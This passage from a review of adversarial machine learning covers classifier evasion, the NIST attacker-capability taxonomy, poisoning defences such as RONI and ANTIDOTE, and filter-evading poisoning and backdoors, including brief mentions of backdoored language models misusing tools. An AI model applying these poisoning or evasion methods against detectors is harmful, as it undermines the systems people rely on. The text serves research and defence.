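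However, this result depends heavily on which inputs form the convex set and how the attacker measures cost. If the accepted inputs form the convex set, as they do for the spherical detector, the lowest-cost evading input need not be at a corner. The best method known in 2010 used random sampling and needed about D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is efficient in theory, but with 1,000 features it means about a million billion queries. If the blocked inputs form the convex set but the attacker measures cost as straight-line distance, the diamond becomes a ball, which has no corners, and finding an input close to the lowest cost can take exponentially many queries.

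The theorem also gives the attacker some generous advantages. The attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can query any combination of them, and the classifier never changes. In a position paper that year, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Classifier Evasion*, listed ten open questions. Half concerned the original problem, such as the exact number of queries needed and whether any broader family of classifiers is equally easy to evade. The others changed what the attacker has or faces:

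- The attacker has some of the training data, or similar data, and can train a private copy of the classifier to guide the search.
- The classifier reveals a numerical score as well as a verdict. If the score is a linear function of D features, D + 1 queries are enough to reconstruct it completely.
- The classifier's answers are partly random, so each query reveals less.
- The attacker must query with real emails or network packets, and some combinations of features correspond to no real object.
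- The classifier retrains on the queries. Labelling them all as harmful might stop the evasion, but it could also make the classifier reject legitimate inputs, which is an attack in itself.

### Specifying capabilities today

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology now publishes a standard vocabulary for these capabilities. The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues) lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI, such as classifiers, and four for attacks on generative AI, such as chatbots.

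| Capability | What it covers | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Adding or changing training examples | Both |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters | Both |
| Query access | Submitting inputs and seeing the outputs | Both |
| Testing data control | Altering the inputs that a deployed model receives | Predictive |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker cannot choose training labels | Predictive |
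| Source code control | Changing the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it uses | Predictive |
| Resource control | Changing documents or web pages that the model reads while in use | Generative |

The last row has no counterpart in the SpamBayes work, because a spam filter only labels a message. A language model may treat text in a document as an instruction, which gives whoever controls the document some control over the model.

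Knowledge is a separate dimension with three grades. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond its answers to queries, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. The SpamBayes attacker, who knows the algorithm but not the training data, would be gray-box. The focused attack varied how much the attacker knew about one email the victim had yet to receive, which these grades do not cover because they describe knowledge of the learning system.

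Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. This is far below the 14,000 in the example above, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the theorem guarantees a nearly minimal cost in the worst case. An attacker may also be able to replace queries with data. Inputs designed to fool a substitute model often fool the real one too, and some researchers have fooled a target this way without querying it at all. That partly answers the 2010 question about attackers who train a private copy.

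There is still no general measure of what a capability is worth to an attacker. The taxonomy links each attack to the capabilities it requires, but it includes no estimate of how much more damage an attacker could do with one capability than with another. Individual experiments provide such estimates, but in units that can't be converted into one another: words per message for the dictionary attack, queries for evasion, and poisoned examples for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues and *SilentCall* studied. Barreno proposed including the value of information in the cost function used to analyse an attack. This would require estimating how many queries a stolen training set is worth, and the answer would probably differ for every system.

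Real attackers may also not want the capabilities that researchers value most. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

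## Techniques for secure learning and how the agenda was taken up

The third research direction in "Open Problems in the Security of Learning" was to develop techniques for secure learning. Barreno and colleagues do not name any in the abstract, but the Berkeley group worked on several between 2008 and 2010. Most of them deal with poisoned training data, either by removing harmful examples before training or by making the learner less sensitive to them.

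### Reject On Negative Impact

Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, tests each new message before the spam filter learns from it. The defender trains one filter on a small set of existing messages and another on the same set plus the new message, then runs both on a quiz set of messages with known labels. If the new message causes substantially more errors, the defender discards it.

In the version that Barreno and colleagues tested in 2010, the defender averages the result over three pairs of training and quiz sets, each with 100 messages. To decide what counts as a substantial effect, the defender first measures the effects of 50 ordinary messages. A new message fails if its effect on accuracy is more than three standard deviations below the median of those 50 effects.

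RONI works very well against the dictionary attack, which puts an entire word list in every message. Nelson and colleagues first tried it in 2008, with training sets of only 20 messages and quiz sets of 50. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two. In the 2010 test, an attacker using the Usenet word list and controlling 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages cut the share of legitimate mail the filter recognised from 97% to 47%. RONI caught every attack message and brought the share back to 95%.

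It did not return to 97% because RONI also rejects about 3% of ordinary messages. Oddly, when there was no attack, removing those messages from the training data raised the share of spam the filter caught from 80% to 87%. The researchers suspected that some ordinary messages resemble attacks and confuse the filter.

RONI does much worse against the focused attack, which aims to block one particular email:

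| Share of the target's words known | Targets classed as legitimate without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages, probably because the attack targets one future email and the quiz set may contain nothing like it. Backdoors in language models pose the same problem, since a test that never includes the trigger will not reveal them.

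RONI also made training about a hundred times slower, although the group had not tried to optimise it, and it might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam. Testing messages one at a time may be another weakness. Nelson pointed out that an attacker could get around a limit on message size by splitting the dictionary across many shorter messages. Splitting might get past RONI too, because each message would do less harm.

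The group's other early defence moved the score cut-offs between "legitimate", "unsure" and "spam" and left the poisoned messages in place. The idea was that a dictionary attack raises the scores of all mail, so legitimate messages should still score lower than spam. In the 2008 test, the adjusted filter never classed legitimate mail as spam, but an attacker who controlled 1% of the inbox could make it label almost all spam "unsure".

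### ANTIDOTE

The group's second case study was a detector of unusual traffic across a whole network. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked it using data from Abilene, a network that connected American universities through 12 hubs. Abilene recorded 54 traffic volumes every five minutes, one for each direction of its 15 links and two for each hub (traffic entering and traffic leaving).

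The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Each measurement is a point y in a space with 54 dimensions. The detector learns the four main directions from past traffic and treats variation along them as normal. What remains is the residual:

r = ‖(y − ȳ) − P(y − ȳ)‖

Here ȳ is the average measurement and P projects onto the four normal directions. If r is too large, the detector raises an alarm.

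Suppose an attacker who controls one hub plans to flood a route with traffic next week. This week the attacker sends junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route in widely varying amounts. PCA fits its normal directions to the largest variations in traffic, so the chaff tilts them towards that route. If a flood of size a makes an angle θ with the normal directions, it adds a residual of a · sin θ. Reducing the angle from 60° to 20° would cut the residual from 0.87a to 0.34a, which may be too small to trigger an alarm.

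Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the poisoned links doubled that figure, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Keeping more than four directions did not help.

These results apply to an attacker who can see how much traffic enters at the hub they control and adds more chaff when there is more traffic. An attacker who switches a fixed amount of chaff on and off at random does less well, because chaff that rises and falls with the existing traffic amplifies its variation and so produces more variance for the same average volume. The group later compared attackers who knew nothing about the traffic, attackers who knew the traffic at one hub, and attackers who knew the whole network.

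An attacker can increase the chaff slowly over several weeks, which the group called a Boiling Frog attack. As with the spherical detector of 2006, each round of retraining makes the next increase look more normal. With 5% more traffic each week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

The defence came a year later in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), which replaced PCA with a version based on robust statistics. Ordinary PCA measures spread by variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. The robust version uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 this is 1, and it stays 1 if an attacker replaces the 14 with a million, while the standard deviation rises from about 1.4 to about 400,000. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold differently, because the standard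 formula would have flagged too much normal traffic.

Nelson's thesis compares the original PCA detector with ANTIDOTE, the robust version, across all 144 routes between hubs. On clean data, they were about equally good at balancing missed attacks against false alarms. With 10% chaff, the original became much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. Even without poisoning, the original treated so much of the variation between Chicago and Los Angeles as normal that attacks on those routes were easy to miss, a weakness that ANTIDOTE removed.

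This result is better than RONI's against the focused attack, but the group tested ANTIDOTE with the same three kinds of chaff it had used against ordinary PCA. An attacker who knew about the robust version might have designed a more effective attack.

### Learning from experts

Both defences assume that the attacker has not touched most of the data. A third approach, which Barreno and colleagues took from online learning theory, makes no such assumption. The defender runs several classifiers, called experts, and combines their answers according to how well each has done so far. The measure of success is regret, the number of errors the combined classifier makes minus the number made by the best single expert in hindsight.

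In a standard method, all the experts start with equal weight. For each email, the defender picks an expert at random in proportion to the weights and follows its verdict. Once the true label is known, the defender cuts the weight of every expert that was wrong by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is well chosen, the expected regret after K emails with M experts is at most

√(K · ln M / 2)

With 10 experts and 10,000 emails, the regret bound is about 107 errors, or 1.1% of the mail. With a million emails, it is about 1,073, or 0.1%. Average regret therefore tends to zero as the number of emails grows, even if an attacker writes every email.

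However, regret only compares the defender with the experts. If a new kind of spam gets past all ten filters and the best one errs on 60% of the mail, the guarantee allows the defender to err on about 60% as well. An attacker can also fool the filters one at a time. If there are two filters and the attacker alternates between spam that fools one and spam that fools the other, each filter is wrong half the time. A defender with zero regret could also be wrong half the time, even though for each message one of the filters is right.

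Regret is also a poor measure of targeted attacks. Blocking a single bid for a contract adds only one error across 10,000 emails, however much the bid was worth. And the method needs the true labels, but people rarely check their spam folders for legitimate mail.

Barreno and colleagues suggested designing a new expert whenever an attack succeeds and adding it to the others. This would help against repeated attacks, but only after someone had noticed the first. The attacker might also control an expert. *Adversarial Policies in Learning Systems with Malicious Experts* (Etesami, Kiyavash and Poor, 2020) analyses this case. The bound above still holds, because it assumes nothing about how the experts reach their answers, and a malicious expert loses weight every time it is wrong.

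In 2010, Bartlett, Rubinstein and four colleagues applied similar mathematics to security budgets. They showed that a defender who moves money in response to past attacks can do nearly as well as one who chose the best fixed allocation in advance, provided the defender doesn't overreact to the latest attack.

### Making queries less useful

Barreno and colleagues had less to offer against attackers who only probe the finished classifier. They suggested making its output partly random, but conceded that this makes the attacker's work harder without hiding anything in principle, and may cause more errors on ordinary data. They thought it would suit only a few situations. They also suggested giving attackers less feedback, as email systems do when they stop sending bounce messages, or even false feedback.

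### Attacks designed to pass the filter

The dictionary attack was not designed to get past RONI, so catching it was a fairly easy test. Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang published a much harder one in 2018. They studied common filters that discard training examples that lie far from their neighbours, fit the model badly or do not match the main directions of variation in the data. Their attacks search for the most damaging examples that still pass these filters, and place them close together so each has near neighbours and doesn't look like an outlier.

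Attacks designed to evade the filters poisoned 3% of the data and raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The same filters stopped earlier attacks that were not designed to evade them. Kearns and Li's theorem rules out only error rates below about 3.1% when an attacker controls 3% of the data, so much better defences are possible in principle.

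One such defence, Sever, followed in 2019. It trains a model, looks for examples that pull the model in an unusual shared direction, removes them and trains again. Its inventors proved that, under certain assumptions about the honest data, poison can do only limited damage. On a spam dataset with 1% poison, Sever had an error rate of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other filters. The error rate without poison was 3%.

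Filters for backdoors have had a similar history. In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry found that poisoned images often leave a recognisable trace inside a neural network, which a defender can use to find and remove the images. By 2022, Qi and colleagues had designed poisoned images that leave much less of a trace.

The poisoned lists of numbers in *Homeopathic Learning* may be even harder to filter, because they look harmless and had no visible effect without clean data. A defender who tested them separately, as RONI does, would have found nothing wrong.

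### Two assessments from 2025

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, are pessimistic about the whole field. For years its standard problem was to stop tiny changes to an image from altering a classifier's answer. Researchers could state exactly how much each pixel was allowed to change, and an attack succeeded if the label was wrong. Even so, progress was slow. The authors argue that language models make everything harder:

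- The problems are harder to define. An attacker can send a chatbot any text at all, and people disagree about which answers are harmful.
- They are harder to solve. An attack program can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace whole words, so automated attacks are weaker. A defence that survives them may still fail against a person.
- They are harder to evaluate. Someone has to judge whether an answer does harm, and whether the defence has made the model worse at its many other tasks. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers often cannot repeat an experiment.

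They warn that another ten years of work may bring little real progress.

The best reply to the complaint about definitions and evaluation is that the older problem was precise partly because it was artificial. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that most defences against small image changes did not correspond to any specific security threat. A real attacker can usually just use a different image. Some of the newer problems are both realistic and easy to score. For example, *SilentCall* tested whether a poisoned model would misuse a software tool, so success was a concrete action rather than a matter of judgment. This answers part of the complaint, but it doesn't make the newer problems easier to solve.

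Rubinstein co-wrote the other assessment, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), which concerns certificates, mainly for inputs that an attacker may have altered. He and his co-authors object that a certificate cannot show whether an input has been attacked. If a certificate covers only very small changes, the defender knows that a slightly larger change might alter the answer, but not whether anyone has made one. Rejecting every input with such a certificate would block harmless ones too. They also object that practitioners have no clear way to choose between certification methods, and that users may take "guaranteed" to mean more safety than the mathematics provides.

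These are arguably mostly problems with how people use certificates. The guarantee holds as long as the attacker stays within the stated limit, and RONI and ANTIDOTE offer no such guarantee. But it is hard to make the limit large enough. To withstand the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, Levine and Feizi's majority-vote method would need at least 501 separate models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text, and all of them would have to agree. This is hardly practical for a large language model.

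### How the agenda was taken up

The Berkeley group continued to work on all three directions but gave the 2008 position paper little visible credit. The group's 2010 journal article cites the 2006 paper and the SpamBayes study but not "Open Problems in the Security of Learning". This may be because the journal received the article in April 2008, before the workshop, although the group revised it two years later.

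That article's open problems include developing the general framework for evaluating defences that Barreno had called for in his thesis, and determining whether more complex models are harder to attack. The article also proposes a "theory of information for security" that would measure the value of leaked information rather than just count bits, because revealing a nine-digit social security number is far more damaging than revealing a nine-digit postal code.

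Five members of the circle then wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which has the same title as the later NIST report. The paper grew out of an invited talk at the 2010 AISec workshop and continued the study of adversarial capabilities, including the practical factors that limit an attacker in a given application. Rubinstein helped edit the workshop's proceedings in 2011, and so did Rachel Greenstadt, who had co-written the other 2008 position paper. Nelson joined Rubinstein as an editor the following year.

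Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar later wrote a book whose final chapter, *Adversarial Machine Learning Challenges* (2019), lists open problems for both machine learning and computer security. They judged that research had "only begun to address the field's complex obstacles". Rubinstein has continued to work on defences. ML Anthology's *Rubinstein, Benjamin I. P* lists a 2025 method for certifying systems that learn how to act from recorded, possibly poisoned, decisions.

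The group's influence is clearest in research on poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which Nelson wrote with Battista Biggio and Pavel Laskov in 2012, uses the group's division of attacks into causative and exploratory. It cites three earlier studies of poisoning, two of them from Berkeley. A practitioners' guide from the technology publisher O'Reilly also recommends using RONI to remove training data that make a model less accurate.

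Research on small changes to images mostly developed separately. It grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could fool neural networks. In *Wild Patterns* (2018), their history of the field, Biggio and Roli call the 2006 Berkeley paper "famous" and complain that the newer work had spread misconceptions about how to evaluate the security of learning. Biggio had worked with Nelson and was defending an older tradition that included his own research. But Gilmer and colleagues, who came from outside that tradition, also observed that the image research had grown with little connection to earlier security work.
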